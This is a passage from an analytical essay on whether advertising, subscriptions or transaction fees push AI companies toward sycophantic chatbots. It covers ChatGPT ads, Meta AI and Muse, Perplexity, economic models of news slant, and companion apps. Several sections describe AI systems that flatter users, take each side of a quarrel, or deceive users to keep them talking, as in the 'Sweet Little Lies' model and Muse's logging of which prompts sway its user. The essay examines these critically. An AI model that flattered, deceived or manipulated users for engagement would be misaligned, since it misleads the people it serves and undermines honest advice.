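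OpenAI has since used some of that room. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an ad start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. Less than three weeks later, *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads, which OpenAI planned to test first while people wait for ChatGPT to generate an image.

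With Sponsored Agents, agreeing with a user could lead much more directly to a sale. Suppose the sister clicks on the hotel's ad and tells its agent that she feels guilty about spending $900 on herself while her mother's bill is due. The hotel would gain directly if the agent told her that she deserves a rest, even if ChatGPT's own answers remained independent of advertising. This is only a possibility, because nobody has published evidence on how these agents respond to such remarks, and OpenAI could require them to discuss only rooms and prices.

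NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* objected on different grounds. It linked the decision to sell ads to internal documents projecting a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026, and argued that technology companies have long put advertising income before ethics. That history is a fair reason for suspicion, but financial pressure isn't unique to advertising, since a large loss also gives a company a motive to raise subscription prices, sell more to businesses or please investors.

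OpenAI usually replies that ads pay for access. Sam Altman made this case in February, after Anthropic, which has refused to put ads in Claude, mocked the idea in Super Bowl commercials. According to AIChief, Altman said that everyone deserves to use AI and that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the entire United States. Free access is a real benefit, particularly for people who can't afford $96 a year. That is a reason to accept the risks of advertising, but it doesn't show that they are small.

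Hitzig had anticipated the point and suggested alternatives. Businesses that use AI to do valuable work once done by employees could pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else. If OpenAI kept the ads, an independent body could have binding power over how it uses personal data, or users could control their data through a trust or cooperative. A surcharge would keep ChatGPT free without ads, but it might drive business customers to cheaper competitors. OpenAI would also still have a reason to want more free users if investors value the company by its audience.

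The company's other reply concerns trust. Awan argued that OpenAI's whole business depends on it, from the consumer app to sales to companies, and that several sources of revenue keep ads from becoming the only one that matters. With ads at perhaps 3% of revenue, that is plausible for now. OpenAI's advertising staff have also told buyers repeatedly that ads can't come at the expense of users, with advertisers' returns second, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.*

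According to Noble Studios, a marketing agency, OpenAI said that the share of people who dismissed an ad had halved between launch and June, and that ads had not measurably changed how people used the app. In August, OpenAI said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the dismissal rate could have fallen either because the ads improved or because people learned to ignore them.

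In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a chatbot that approved of their conduct more than one that disapproved. If OpenAI puts trust before revenue but measures it by asking users or tracking whether they return, a more agreeable ChatGPT could score better without deserving more trust. The company could reduce this risk by also testing whether the trust is deserved, for example by giving the model each side of the same quarrel separately and checking whether it agrees with both.

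### What advertisers want near their ads

Advertisers have their own interests in what ChatGPT tells people. A hotel does not want its name below an answer that endorses a user's hatred of an ethnic group or encourages a plan for revenge. OpenAI lets qualifying advertisers list "negative phrases" to avoid. In October it announced trials in which DoubleVerify and IAS, two companies that check where ads appear, will evaluate whether an ad's surroundings suit the brand.

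The need to keep conversations suitable for ads can discourage mirroring. An assistant that adopts an angry user's opinions and language will produce more conversations unfit for ads than one that stays calm and moderate. When advertisers pay per view, OpenAI loses a sale with each unsuitable answer. An advertiser could also leave if a screenshot of its ad beside an ugly reply spread online, and that risk adds to the expected loss L in the formula.

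Pressure from advertisers may make extreme agreement less common without reducing ordinary flattery. OpenAI can satisfy an advertiser by withholding the ad and leaving the answer unchanged, which makes ChatGPT no less agreeable. Advertisers also can't read people's conversations, so they may never learn what ChatGPT told someone. And they have little reason to object to ordinary flattery. A company selling weekend trips would not be offended if ChatGPT told the sister that she has done more than her share and told the brother that an even split is fair.

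### Has ChatGPT become more agreeable since ads began?

No published study appears to have measured ChatGPT's agreement with users both before and after ads began. Klem and Peters tested the app in May 2026, three months into the US ad test, but they had no comparable result from January. Their API results can't substitute for one, because the app differs from the API in more than its ads.

The staggered rollout would be hard to use as a natural experiment. A researcher could submit the same pairs of conflicts from a country with ads and one without, or from a free account and a $20 Plus account. But if OpenAI trained a single model for all of them, the answers would match even if advertising had influenced the training. If the free and Plus answers differed, the reason could equally be that the free plan uses a cheaper model.

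Comparing successive models would capture changes in training, but OpenAI changes its models for many reasons at once. It had been trying to reduce sycophancy since 2025, so agreement could fall after February even if advertising made the models more agreeable than they would otherwise have been. A rise could just as well be a response to customers' complaints that GPT-5 was cold.

OpenAI could test whether ads change how people use ChatGPT by randomly withholding them from some free users. This experiment would not show whether advertising changes how the company trains its models. To learn that, outsiders would need to see the A/B test results behind each release and know how much weight managers gave to return visits and ad revenue. They could then see whether OpenAI had rejected a less agreeable model because users returned to it less often.

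## Meta AI and Perplexity: two other decisions about advertising

OpenAI sells ads that appear with ChatGPT's answers. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses what people tell its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads they see elsewhere in its apps. Perplexity, a start-up that answers questions by searching the web, sold ads under its answers for about a year and then stopped.

### How Meta uses conversations

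On 1 October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI features to personalize the ads, posts and videos it shows them. The change took effect on 16 December. In the company's example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Meta already inferred people's interests from the pages they liked.

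Meta said it doesn't show people ads based on conversations about sensitive topics, including health, religion, politics, philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, and trade union membership. It did not make the same promise about the posts and videos it recommends.

Users can adjust their ad preferences, but MacRumors (2025) reported that the only way to keep Meta from using their AI conversations was to stop using the AI. Meta initially excluded some places from this policy, including the European Union and the United Kingdom. Chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp also don't affect what someone sees on Facebook or Instagram unless they have added WhatsApp to Accounts Center, which links a person's accounts across Meta's apps.

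Suppose the sister tells Meta AI that her mother's illness has worn her out and that she would love a weekend of hiking. Under its rule, Meta should not use the illness to show her ads, but it can use the hiking. The quarrel with her brother is harder to classify. A general view about what children owe their parents might count as a philosophical belief, but an argument over a $3,000 bill probably doesn't.

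### What candour is worth

Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's $51.2 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to Briefly's *Meta's higher spending in pursuit of AI payoff shakes investors*. If conversations with its assistant improved ad targeting enough to raise that income by a hypothetical 0.5%, Meta would gain about $1 billion a year without placing any ads in the conversations. That would match the annualized revenue of ChatGPT's ad business at the end of August 2026. It would amount to about $1 a year for each of the billion people who Meta says use its assistant each month. Fortune (2025) noted that the billion includes people who use the assistant inside Meta's other apps.

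When advertisers pay per view, the fiftieth ad in ChatGPT earns as much as the first. Meta, by contrast, benefits from the sister's first mention of hiking but gains almost nothing from her tenth. A long conversation in which she repeats her complaints about her brother uses computing power and reveals little that advertisers want to know. It may also take up time she would have spent on Instagram, where Meta does show ads. Meta gains most from users who talk frankly about many parts of their lives.

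As with ads in ChatGPT, a chatbot that agrees with users could encourage them to be this frank. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt better understood by a sycophantic chatbot, but they didn't measure whether people revealed more information that advertisers could use.

An assistant can also get people to talk about themselves without taking their side. Meta might learn more if its assistant asked the sister what she would do with a free weekend than if it praised her patience. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's models to earn more hearts from users, the models asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on approval could therefore reduce what Meta learns. A company that profits when users speak openly has at least as much reason to build an assistant that asks questions as one that agrees.

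### Chatbots that write first

Meta has also tested chatbots that start conversations. People had made these characters with AI Studio, Meta's tool for building custom chatbots, and contractors at the data-labelling firm Alignerr helped train them for Project Omni. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, which relied on documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that the project's guidelines said it would benefit users and eventually raise "re-engagement and user retention".

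Meta set limits on these messages. A chatbot could write first only to someone who had started a chat with it and exchanged at least five messages within two weeks, and it stopped if the person didn't answer its first follow-up. According to Windows Report's *AI might not be your best friend*, Meta also expected the chatbots to avoid emotionally heavy or controversial subjects unless the user had raised them. The sister would have raised one by complaining to a character about her brother, so the character could presumably ask a few days later how things had gone with him. It would have heard only her account.

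The guidelines show that Meta wanted people to return, but not that Meta rewarded agreement. A reminder can bring someone back regardless of what the chatbot says next, and a film suggestion may work as well as sympathy. Meta has not published figures on how much the messages raised retention.

Critics were more worried about the combined effect of the messages and the advertising policy. In a joint letter with the Center for Digital Democracy, the privacy group EPIC (2025) called Meta's use of chats part of a deliberate expansion of "surveillance-driven" marketing. It cited analysts who thought unprompted messages could "dramatically boost engagement". This could create a loop in which a message restarts a conversation, the user reveals an interest, and Meta uses that interest to sell ads in another app. The analysts were making a prediction, though, and Meta's limits on follow-ups would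 slow the loop.

### Subscriptions and Muse

In May 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta AI would eventually earn money from either ads or subscriptions. On 15 September 2026, Meta launched Meta One, a subscription service that offers better AI and extra features in Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. The service had already reached 15 million subscriptions and trials (Reuters, *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features*, 2026). Plans cost from $2.99 to $499 a month (Bell, *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*, 2026). The 15 million figure is a poor measure of demand for the assistant because it includes trials and people who may have wanted only the other features. As of early December 2026, there was no clear sign that Meta had begun placing ads inside Meta AI's replies.

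Meta made a different choice for Muse, an AI agent that can send emails, book travel and shop for its user. It launched Muse for American adults on 8 September, as a separate app and through WhatsApp, according to *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). The company says it does not share Muse's data with its advertising system. It plans to make money from paid plans at $20 and $100 a month and from small transaction fees, although it expects most use to be free. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) attributes the change to the need for trust, since people won't give an agent they distrust access to their emails and finances. Some of Muse's privacy protections do not cover Meta AI in Facebook and Instagram.

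Meta tried to build attachment even though it kept conversations away from advertising. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the agent's internal instructions, which tell it to "strengthen your relationship" with the user by adapting how it talks and noticing inside jokes. Every hour, Muse updates its files on the user and the people the user mentions, including their disputes. It also records which kinds of prompts influence the user best. Meta did not dispute these findings and said Muse remembers what matters to people so it can help them.

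The instruction to adapt how it talks is a form of mirroring, though TIME quoted no instruction for Muse to endorse a user's moral views. The files could still lead it to do so. Jain and colleagues found that several models faulted people less often when given a short profile of the user. The sister's Muse would also learn about the quarrel mostly from her, though it might get some of her brother's side by reading his emails to her.

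A transaction fee also gives Meta a stake in what the sister decides. At an invented rate of 2%, Meta would earn $18 if Muse booked her a $900 weekend away, and nothing if Muse persuaded her to put the money towards her mother's care. But people may stop letting an agent buy things for them if it talks them into purchases they regret. Meta may not wait long for this income. According to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*, Zuckerberg said on the company's October earnings call that he wanted Muse to make money sooner.

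### Why Perplexity dropped its ads

Perplexity was one of the first AI services to carry ads. In 2024 it began testing sponsored answers below its own, according to MacRumors' *Perplexity Abandons AI Advertising Strategy Over Trust Worries* (2026). It stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025 and was phasing out its existing ads by the end of the year. Its executives explained the decision to the Financial Times in February 2026, days after OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT.

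One executive explained the decision by saying that people will keep using and paying for a product like Perplexity only if they trust it to give them "the best possible answer". Hart reports in *Perplexity joins anti-ad camp as AI companies battle over trust and revenue* that executives also worried that ads could leave people "doubting everything".

An Ipsos poll cited by eMarketer gives some support to that worry. In the poll, 63% of American adults said ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less, while fewer than a quarter said the opposite. People's behaviour may differ from what they tell pollsters, and OpenAI has reported no measurable loss of trust among its users since it introduced ads.

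Perplexity also had a commercial reason to stop. eMarketer linked the October decision to the company's struggles to make money from AI search. Perplexity does not seem to have published what its ads earned, but the amount was probably small. It had accepted fewer than 0.5% of the brands that wanted to advertise, and its advertising executive had left, according to TBPN Digest's *perplexity kills its ads product less than a year into testing* (2026), a summary of a podcast. Perplexity may have stopped both because it cared about trust and because the ad business wasn't working.

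Most of Perplexity's revenue already came from subscriptions. The Deep View's *Perplexity shuns ads for enterprises, devices* (2026) reported that the company kept its free version and planned to pay for it through partnerships with device makers. In November 2026 its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said that annualized revenue had just passed $1 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026).

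Perplexity does not appear to have brought ads back by the end of 2026, but it has not permanently ruled them out. In February its executives said only that it might never need them. Srinivas now thinks the company could go public as early as 2027, according to Dobler (2026, *Srinivas*). New shareholders might ask why a free version with many users carries no ads.

### What each company would lose without ads

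A company that drops its ads gains revenue only if its other income grows by more than the ads brought in. If ads bring in a share *a* of revenue, the other income has to grow by more than *a*/(1 − *a*). If ads brought in 1% of Perplexity's revenue, greater trust would have to raise its other income by just over 1%. Meta gets 98% of its revenue from ads, so its other income would have to become 50 times as large to replace them.

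Even very large legal costs are unlikely to change that sum. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta took a charge of about $10 billion for a settlement with state attorneys general over young people's safety on its platforms. On the day it reported its results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, which Meta plans to appeal. It still made an operating profit of $13 billion on revenue of $64.6 billion that quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). These cases concern social media rather than chatbots, but they suggest that the expected loss *L* can be very large and still arrive years after the conduct that caused it.

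However, a company's main source of income doesn't determine how it treats each product. Meta could keep Muse's conversations out of its ad system because the agent was new and had no advertising income to lose. Meta AI provides data that may already be improving the ads in Meta's feeds, so a similar promise for Meta AI would cost more.

Neither company's decision is evidence about moral agreement. Nobody appears to have tested Meta AI with both sides of the same quarrels before and after December 2025, or Perplexity before and after it dropped its ads. Perplexity could also tell both siblings that they are right and still keep the trust its executives wanted to protect, since each sibling could believe they had received the best possible answer.

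Even without ads, Perplexity wants people to depend on it. Srinivas has argued that AI companies should stop chasing a billion users and help millions of people earn more through deep use, so that they come to rely on the product, according to 华尔街见闻's *Perplexity CEO：AI时代，赚钱不再靠流量，是靠帮用户赚更多*. Someone who uses Perplexity to make money will probably notice if it flatters them about a bad investment, but may be slower to notice flattery about a family argument.

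## What economic models say about advertising and subscriptions

Economic theory only partly supports the idea, often assumed by critics of advertising, that ads reward a company for pleasing users more than subscriptions do. The Japan Times commentary relied on a version of this idea when it argued that monthly fees lead developers to make assistants useful. In models of the news business, however, newspapers that charge their readers have strong reasons to tell them what they want to hear. Recent models of AI companies deal mostly with ads, quality and prices, and none seems to compare how much agreement a company would choose under each revenue model.

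### Why newspapers confirm what readers believe

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assumed that readers enjoy news that fits their beliefs but dislike blatant distortion. A newspaper receives some data, such as a new unemployment figure, and slants its report through its choice of facts, experts and headline. It doesn't have to print anything false. A reader's satisfaction is

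U = u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here u is the basic value of reading the news, s is the slant, and n is the reported news, which is the data d plus the slant. The reader's belief is b, and the price of the paper is P. The parameter χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ measures how much she likes news that confirms her belief.

If all readers share a belief, the slant that satisfies them most is φ/(χ + φ) times the gap between their belief and the data, where φ is the weight they put on confirmation and χ is the weight they put on accuracy. Suppose the data point to 2% growth and readers expect 4%. If they care equally about confirmation and accuracy, the newspaper does best by giving the impression of 3% growth. If they care only about accuracy, φ is zero and the newspaper reports the data without slant. Adding a second newspaper doesn't reduce the slant, because both slant the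 same way and competition only lowers the price.

When readers disagree, two competing newspapers divide them by belief. In Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006), Mullainathan compared the newspapers to sellers on a beach. If both set up in the middle, they can compete only on price, so one goes left and the other right. Each can then charge more to customers who don't want to walk to the other end. Someone who reads both newspapers can still get a balanced picture, because their slants offset each other.

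These newspapers earn money only from the cover price, and they move apart to avoid a price war. Suppose instead that both were free and earned the same amount from advertisers per reader. Each could then win readers from the other by moving toward the middle, as long as readers at the extremes kept reading. Advertising would make the newspapers agree less with committed readers on either side. Mullainathan and Shleifer did not analyse that case, but the result follows from the same reasoning about location.

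Advertisers may also care about an audience's mood. Ellman and Germano begin their work on newspapers and advertisers with a remark by Patrick Le Lay, then president of the French television channel TF1, who said its programmes relax viewers between commercials and that "what we are selling to Coca-Cola is human brain time." If agreement made chatbot users more receptive to ads, advertisers might pay more to reach them, and subscription companies would lack that reason to please users. But someone would first have to show that agreement has this effect.

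Readers who want only the truth can also reward agreement. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro assumed that readers don't know how good a newspaper is and judge it partly by whether its reports seem plausible. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the economy is growing. She thinks half of all papers are always right and the other half are right 60% of the time. If a paper reports growth, she raises her estimate of the chance that it is always right from 50% to 59%. If it reports a recession, she lowers her estimate to 31%. A paper with weak evidence of a recession therefore risks its reputation by printing it. As Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains, a paper may hold back evidence it believes to be true, and the more firmly its customers hold a view, the less likely it is to contradict them.

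In this model, bias falls when readers later learn the truth, and competition can reduce it because a rival may expose a false report. Neither would help the siblings much, because no later event will settle who owes what to their mother. A reputation for good judgment is valuable whether a company charges fees or sells ads, so the model doesn't imply that either kind of company would agree with users more.

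### When every reader gets a different answer

A newspaper prints the same edition for everyone and has to choose which readers to please, but an AI assistant can give different answers to a sister and brother who are quarreling. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's terms, each user becomes a separate market in which all the readers share one belief. If an impartial view of the quarrel stands in for the data in their model, the best slant for the company favors the sister in her conversation and the brother in his.

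This change removes the moderating effect that advertising could have on newspapers, because an ad-funded assistant no longer has to take a middle position to attract both siblings. Competition doesn't lead assistants to take different positions either, since each can agree with the sister. If she consults a second assistant, as a careful reader might buy a second paper, she may just hear her own opinion again.

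The price P is also separate from the slant in the formula, so the answer that lets a subscription company charge the sister most is also the one most likely to bring her back to a free assistant with ads. The revenue model affects how much the company earns by pleasing her, but not which answer pleases her most. That answer usually stops short of full agreement, like the preferred level that Conlon and Schwardmann think existing models may already be near.

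Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about personal answers in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. In their model, several AI companies want to steer people's decisions, as a drug manufacturer might with an assistant for doctors. Each user tries the assistants and picks the one that helps her most. They assume that the companies' aims differ enough for some weighted mix of them to match each user's interests. If companies can tailor their assistants to each user, competition lets every user do nearly as well as she would with an assistant that shared her aims and had all the companies' information. If each company must offer everyone the same assistant, users may learn nothing useful, because a company may withhold information from all of them to prevent a few from acting on it.

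So the ability to give personal answers isn't harmful in itself. But the result holds only if users recognize which assistant leads to better decisions. If the sister instead chooses the one that makes her feel vindicated, companies will compete to make her feel that way.

### When showing an ad is worth it

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, modelled a company that offers a free assistant and hopes to turn its users into subscribers. Each time a free user asks a question, the company decides whether to put an ad in the answer. The user then either uses the answer or goes elsewhere. Good experiences without ads make her more likely to stay and eventually subscribe, while repeated ads make her more likely to leave. The company should show an ad only if

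R × p + β(W_ad − W_free) ≥ 0

R is the ad revenue if the user uses the answer, and p is the chance that she does. W_ad and W_free are her expected future value to the company after an answer with an ad and after one without. β is the weight on future income, a number below 1.

Suppose the sister asks about hotels, an ad would pay 10 cents, and there is an 80% chance that she uses the answer. The ad is worth 8 cents now. Her future value is $2.00 without the ad and $1.95 with it, and β is 0.95, so the ad costs the company 4.75 cents in future income. The company should show the ad because it brings in more than it costs. If she asks for a soup recipe and the ad would pay only 3 cents, the ad would bring in 2.4 cents and still cost 4.75, so the company should not show it. If she is close to subscribing and an ad-free answer would raise her future value to $2.40, the hotel ad would cost about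 43 cents, and the company should not show that ad either.

In a simulation with 500 users, a company that always showed ads earned more at first but lost users and gained subscribers slowly. Removing the ads later didn't fully repair the damage. Strong competitors made ad-free answers more attractive for the company, because annoyed users could leave more easily. It is unsettled whether seeing ads makes people quicker or slower to subscribe. The main model assumes quicker, while an extension in the appendix assumes slower.

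Zhang and colleagues modelled ads, retention and subscriptions, but not the content of the answer. Their reasoning still applies if the company instead chooses between an agreeable answer and a candid one. If neither answer brings in extra money immediately, the choice depends on which does more for the user's future value to the company. Competition could then lead a company that is afraid of losing a user to show that user fewer ads and, if that user likes agreement, to flatter them more.

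### How ads change the price of avoiding them

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a company with no competitors that designs a menu of plans, choosing the quality of the answers, the amount of advertising and the price for each. Better answers take more computing power. Ads make answers less useful, for example because people trust them less or hold back private details, but better answers make the ads more valuable. The company can't tell in advance how much each person values quality, so it has to make each plan attractive to the people it is meant for.

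Ji and colleagues found that advertising can pay for useful service for people who would get none if the company sold only subscriptions. It can also raise the price of an ad-free plan that hasn't changed. Suppose a subscriber values the best plan, which has no ads, at $30 a month. She could instead pay $10 for a middle plan she values at $18, which would leave her $8 better off, so the company can charge at most $22 for the best plan. If ads reduce the middle plan's value to her to $15, the company can charge up to $25 for the best plan. Some people on fully ad-supported plans gain from advertising, while people on the middle and ad-free plans lose.

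A moderate limit on ads can therefore benefit users more than a ban or no limit, because it makes cheaper plans more useful but still leaves money to fund them. When computing gets cheaper, the company offers better answers and fewer ads, but its total ad revenue can still rise because the remaining ads become more valuable.

This model doesn't include agreement either, and its single scale of quality doesn't suit the siblings' case well, because each would prefer a different verdict. But if users see agreement as quality, a company can offer more of it without buying more computing power. The company would also have a reason to reserve the most agreeable version for paying customers, since a very agreeable free plan would make the paid one harder to sell. OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to subscribers after August 2025, though the cost of running an extra model could also explain that.

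In a model by Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024), users of a digital platform are worse off when it earns money from ads than when it sells subscriptions. Intense advertising makes naive users too optimistic about products, so they buy too much, and their demand raises prices for better-informed users as well. Competition doesn't solve the problem. The harm comes from misleading ads, so the result applies to flattery only if an AI's agreement makes people easier to sell to.

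### A chatbot that chooses how often to mislead

The existing model that comes closest to describing how a company chooses its level of sycophancy is about chatbots for emotional support. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) assumes that the chatbot knows whether a user needs support and gains whenever she keeps talking. The user doesn't know whether she does, and continues only if she thinks the chance that she needs help is high enough.

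Suppose 30 of 100 users need support, and each user keeps talking to the chatbot if they think there is at least a 50% chance that they need it. An honest chatbot would keep 30 of them talking. The most profitable chatbot tells those 30 the truth and also tells 30 of the other 70 that they need support. Half of the 60 people who hear this need support, so the chance is exactly 50% and all 60 continue. The chatbot can mislead fewer users if they are more sceptical. If they required a 60% chance, it could mislead only 20.

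Self-knowledge also protects users. If their own sense of whether they need support is right two times out of three, the chatbot can mislead only 15 people, because those who feel fine are harder to convince. The 30 who need support would continue anyway, so 45 people keep talking. The formula in *Sweet Little Lies* gives a total of only 30, so it seems to contain an algebra error.

Pahuja and colleagues concluded that the deception doesn't make users worse off, but they compared the deceptive chatbot with one that gives people no useful information. In the example, 70 of the 100 users make the right decision about whether to keep talking, the same number as if none of them had used the chatbot, because the lies cancel the benefit of the truthful messages. With an honest chatbot, all 100 would make the right decision.

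The profitable lie in this model is also a poor example of sycophancy, because the chatbot tells people who feel fine that something is wrong. A company that rewards longer conversations may end up with a chatbot that contradicts its users. The model has no prices, ads or competing companies, so it can't show whether the way a company earns revenue matters.

Other formal work on sycophancy does not model the company. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) examines an AI that learns to agree because its training feedback favours agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) takes the agreement as given and examines how it shapes people's beliefs. An MIT model that PPC Land described does the same. In that model, a chatbot can confirm a false belief using only carefully selected truths, much as a newspaper slants its reports.

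### When each revenue model rewards agreement

Without a model that compares revenue models directly, a simplified version of the accounting formula from the start can show what the answer depends on. Suppose a company makes its assistant more agreeable. A share q of users notice, and their chance of staying falls by l. The others don't notice, and their chance of staying rises by g. A retained user is worth V, and E is the average profit or loss per user from any extra use. Leaving out upgrades and lawsuits, the change pays if

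(1 − q)gV + E > qlV

If extra use doesn't affect profit, E is zero and V cancels out. The change then raises profit whenever q is below g/(g + l), whether the company sells ads or subscriptions. For example, if agreement makes users who don't notice it 2 percentage points more likely to stay and users who do notice it 18 points less likely to stay, the change raises profit as long as fewer than 10% notice. The revenue model affects how much the company gains or loses, but it can change whether agreement is profitable only through extra use or by changing which users matter to profit.

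The table adds two hours of use per user, at a serving cost of 10 cents an hour unless stated otherwise. The advertising figures for ChatGPT come from the earlier estimates of $2.50 per user now and $83 in 2030.

| Invented case | Value of a retained user | Profit from extra use, per user | Agreement pays if fewer than this share notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $100 | −$0.20 | 9% |
| Subscription, $1 an hour to serve | $100 | −$2.00 | Never pays |
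| Ads earning 25 cents an hour | $10 | +$0.30 | 25% |
| Ads at ChatGPT's estimated present level | $2.50 | −$0.04 | 2% |
| Ads at OpenAI's projection for 2030 | $83 | +$5.34 | 42% |

If an hour of use earns more in ad revenue than it costs to provide, advertising rewards agreement in more situations than subscriptions do. At ChatGPT's estimated current ad revenue, the opposite holds. This assumes that agreement makes people use an assistant for longer, and there is little evidence that it does.

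Sycophancy can keep users from noticing faults that would make them leave. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that someone uses an AI whose picture of their values is out of date. In one example, raising sycophancy from 0 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 increases that chance from 37% to 82%. The AI fits the user's values no better, but the mismatch is harder to see. Warnings may only partly help. In the MIT model, simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how often, were still not fully protected.

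People who notice the flattery don't always leave, either. Many of the Reddit users whose posts Noshin and colleagues studied believed that companies flatter people on purpose to keep them engaged, but some still used ChatGPT for practical tasks. A subscriber who does this still pays the full fee, and a free user still asks about topics that carry ads, such as hotels and phones. In the formula, this makes l smaller, so agreement can be profitable even if many people notice it.

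As the earlier subscription example showed, a flat fee discourages agreement only if the extra conversations are expensive for the company. In the table, the cost has to reach $1 an hour before it cancels the whole gain from retention. Falling computing costs would therefore weaken this restraint on subscription companies, and would make each hour of ad-supported use more profitable.

**Ease of switching.** If people can change assistants easily, a company gains more by pleasing them and loses more when they catch it flattering them. Doubling both effects in the table moves the limit for the basic subscription from 9% to 9.5%, and for ads at 25 cents an hour from 25% to 17.5%, so easy switching makes the two revenue models more alike. A free user can leave without doing anything, while a subscriber has to cancel and may forget. A company with many forgetful subscribers therefore has less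 reason to flatter them than one that has to keep free users coming back every day. Zhang and colleagues' main model makes the extreme assumption that subscribers never leave, so a company gains nothing by pleasing people who have already subscribed.

A company that charges everyone the same fee gains most by pleasing people who are undecided about paying, because its most attached users will renew anyway. When revenue rises with use, the attached users matter more. Suppose 900 people each use an assistant for 10 hours a year and 100 people each use it for 500 hours. The 100 heavy users provide 10% of the revenue under a flat fee but about 85% if every hour earns the same amount from ads. Expensive plans for heavy users, such as those at $200 a month, make subscription revenue depend more on use.

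This difference strengthens the case against advertising only if heavy users want more agreement than other people do. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the chatbot moved people who used AI at least weekly further from their initial leanings than it moved less frequent users. The experiment measured their decisions, not what they wanted to hear, and someone who uses AI every week may spend far less than 500 hours a year with it. Still, a company that sells ads by the view can't assume that its heaviest users come for flattery, and a subscriber about to cancel may only want better help with a spreadsheet.

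## Companion apps, where users pay for a relationship

In the invented figures at the start, the companion app gained $800,000 from a more agreeable chatbot, mainly because each user it kept was worth $100. One of the best-known real companion apps earned far less than $100 per user, even though people spent a lot of time in it.

The app Replika gives each user one companion, which remembers personal details and sends unprompted messages. Character.AI offers millions of characters, many made by users, and people often switch between them for roleplay and storytelling.

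### How Replika and Character.AI make money

Replika promises on its help pages that chatting will always be free, and it sells voice calls, roleplay options and customization to subscribers. *Replika AI Companion*, a directory entry checked against the company's website in December 2026, lists a free plan of around 100 messages, so free chat now seems to be limited. The Plus plan costs $79.99 a year and includes unlimited chat and full memory. Max costs $89.99 and adds more call time and more selfies from the companion. Replika's privacy policy rules out using conversations for advertising. No reliable current figure for its revenue seems to be available.

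Character.AI's finances are much better known, because the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and its chief executive, Colin Adams, had to describe them under oath. Messaging is free and unlimited, and paid plans start at $4.99 a month, according to *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*. The company added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. In August 2026 it earned $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). Those sums make up all of the month's $5.3 million in revenue, so in-app purchases can't have added much.

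Character.AI spent more on computing than it brought in. It spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, or about $7 million a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That was down from $13.8 million a month in 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

Adams put the number of monthly users at 12 million. On average, each therefore brought in about 44 cents a month and used about 58 cents of computing, before staff costs. If free users account for most of the computing, as seems likely, the ads they saw covered only about a third of its cost. An extra hour of conversation with a free user would then have lost money, however attached that user was.

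Character.AI said active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day in the app. A year or so earlier, its then chief executive had given a figure of 80 minutes for 20 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. If both averages cover the same kind of user, total time in the app fell by about 10% while the average rose by half, which may mean that casual users left and devoted ones stayed. FoxData's *Character.AI Enters AI Microdrama Market* gives a far lower outside estimate of 8 to 9 minutes a day in April 2026. Differences in method can't easily explain such a wide gap, so the two-hour figure should be treated with caution.

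### Why attachment is worth money

Replika once let subscribers, but not free users, exchange sexual messages with their companions. In February 2023 the company removed the feature for everyone. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject", according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024).

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that about half of Replika's users had designated their companion as a romantic partner. Members of a 60,000-person Reddit forum wrote that the company had "lobotomized" their companions. Some felt heartbroken or sexually rejected, and some reported suicidal thoughts. The share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. People who post there are probably more attached than most users, but they are also the customers a subscription company least wants to lose. In March, Replika let people who had joined before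 February return to the earlier version.

A company can charge more when its customers can't get the same thing elsewhere. A competitor that copies Replika's voice calls still can't supply a companion that remembers a user's last three years. *Alignment Is Not Enough* mentions a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission alleging that Replika lured people into dependency. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) reports that some customers complained in reviews that the chatbot's affection was a trick to sell the premium plan.

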